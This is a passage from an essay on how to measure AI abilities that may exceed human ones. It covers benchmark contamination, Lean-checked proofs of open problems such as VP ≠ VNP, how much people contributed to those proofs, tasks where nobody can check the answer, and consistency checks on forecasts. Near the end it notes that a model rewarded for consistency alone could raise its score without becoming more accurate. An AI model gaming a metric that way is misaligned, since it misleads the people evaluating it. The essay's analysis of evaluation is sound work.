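Astra took a revised version of the test, in which Epoch AI had corrected errors in the answer key and removed some problems. Those changes may explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it, because the best score had already risen from about three problems to 23 on what seems to be the old version.

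Contamination is harder to exclude. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI had early access to nearly all of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, according to the same paper. Problems that nobody has solved avoid this difficulty.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from such problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes its 68 questions, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. It writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks whether every step follows from the ones before, so the benchmark needs no answer key.

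The largest results have come from work outside benchmarks, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP shows how this kind of checking works. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas get longer as the grid grows, and for 13 rows and 13 columns each has more than six billion terms.

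Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a shortcut for computing it is to turn many of the entries into zeros before multiplying anything out. For the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is −2 and the permanent is 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the second row into (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for permanents.

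In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. This is hard to prove because a proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that VP ≠ VNP. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, using a partly different approach. Both companies also published their proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's version.

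NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Lean checks the statement in its files, but not whether that statement matches the one in the accompanying paper. A grader still has to compare the two, but doesn't have to follow Anthropic's 70-page argument. People can therefore grade a proof that they could not have found and might not understand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme example. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and several checkers have verified all of them.

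A list of open problems contains only problems that people have not solved, and this selection favours models, as it did with the 1,000 candidate puzzles. Many open problems have also had little attention. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model, or 9%. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of computing per solution. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so it is unclear whether the model did better on those that few people had tried.

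The best-known problems are a stronger test because many mathematicians have worked on them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in a ranking called Proof of Atlas. These could still be the famous problems that are easiest for models. That concern applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had chosen it as a challenge for AI long beforehand. Understanding AI points out that Nick Bostrom imagined an AI asked to prove it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

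METR (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure of progress in mathematics, because the value of each result is hard to quantify. A count gives a famous conjecture the same weight as a minor one. But to show that models can find answers that no person has found, one such proof is enough.

### How much came from people

An AI system's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones, builds on work by the researchers Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. David Turturean, also a researcher, developed the system, gave it the problem and checked the results, and the system had a complete proof on the third day, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

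A person contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the account of Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right way to carry them over. The argument also builds on an older one by Stepanov for a related problem. Near the end, though, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me". Because the proof was joint work, it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

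People did much less in OpenAI's October release. Mowshowitz reports that most of the solutions came from a single prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was open. Mathematicians had still posed the questions and developed most of the concepts.

Some apparent discoveries are forgotten proofs, and a model that finds one has searched the literature well but has not produced new mathematics. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved". Some of these changes only recorded solutions that were already years old, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

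A model's use of published work does not weaken the case against a human ceiling when no earlier solution exists. Mathematicians had read the same papers, and human proofs also build on earlier work. A model that had only learned what specialists have written could not have proved VP ≠ VNP, because none of them had written a proof. Training on rewards may have helped, since a proof checker can identify which attempts succeed.

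Researchers can test models on an open problem only once, because later models may train on the published solution. In an open letter after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without adding to anyone's understanding.

### When nobody can check the answer

Proof checkers cannot verify the results of most work. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim argues that models could become far better than the best people at many such tasks without anyone noticing, because the tests rely on human judgement.

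Manheim's main example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs correctly by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because a grandmaster might have marked a program's winning move as a mistake. Chess avoided the problem because programs can play each other, and the rules decide who wins.

Medical scans have no such rules. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and doctors find 40 of the cases. A model finds the same 40 and eight more that no doctor can see, with no false alarms. If the doctors' diagnoses are the answer key, those eight count as errors, so the model scores 99.2%, while a program that copied the doctors would score 100%.

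The earlier calculations on translation and essay scoring established that human labels can show that a system is better than the people who gave them, if those people's mistakes are independent. Manheim's argument therefore applies mainly to mistakes that experts share, such as the eight cancers that every doctor misses, which asking more doctors would not reveal.

Later events sometimes supply the missing answer. If the eight patients develop visible tumours within a year, their records will show that the model was right. Manheim accepts this but doubts that anyone will check. His doubt seems too pessimistic for cancer, where hospitals already keep follow-up records, but reasonable for mistakes with less obvious consequences.

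Treatment is harder to test than diagnosis. If a model recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the question by giving some patients the model's treatment and others the usual one. But doctors would have to agree to a treatment they believe is worse, so the recommendations furthest beyond human knowledge would be hardest to test.

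Even a good measure may have a limit that hides part of a model's ability. Manheim notes that driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but must obey speed limits. Accident statistics therefore can't show whether the cars would be safer than people at much higher speeds.

### Consistency checks

Another proposal is to look for contradictions among a model's answers. If two answers contradict each other, a grader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which.

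When a model's forecasts are inconsistent, a grader can calculate the minimum amount by which the inconsistency worsens its score before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two forecasts add up to 120%. Lowering each by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, improves the sum of their Brier scores whatever happens (lower is better). If the event happens, the sum falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it doesn't, from 0.74 to 0.72. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, lowering each by d/2 improves the sum by d²/2.

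Current systems would probably pass this simple check. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes misapply probability. More complicated checks might catch those errors.

But a consistent model can still be useless. One that gives a 50% chance to every event and to its opposite passes the check above, even though its forecasts give no information about what will happen. A medical model that always gives the same diagnosis for the same scan may be wrong every time. If developers rewarded consistency alone, a model could improve its score without becoming more accurate. Consistency checks can therefore show that a model is imperfect, but not that it is better than people.

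Language models could be most useful for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a particular party wins an election. If the party loses, nobody can score that forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year ago, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still consider them worse than top superforecasters.

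A consistency check links the conditional forecasts to others. If A is the party winning and B is a recession, then:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

Suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance that a party wins an election, a 30% chance of a recession if it wins, and a 20% chance of a recession if it loses. The overall chance of a recession must then be 25%. If the model forecasts 40% instead, at least one of its four forecasts is wrong. A forecast of 25% would be consistent with the other three, but that wouldn't show that the conditional forecasts are right. A model that swapped them, giving 20% if the party wins and 30% if it loses, would also get 25% overall, and a voter worried about a recession would draw the opposite conclusion.
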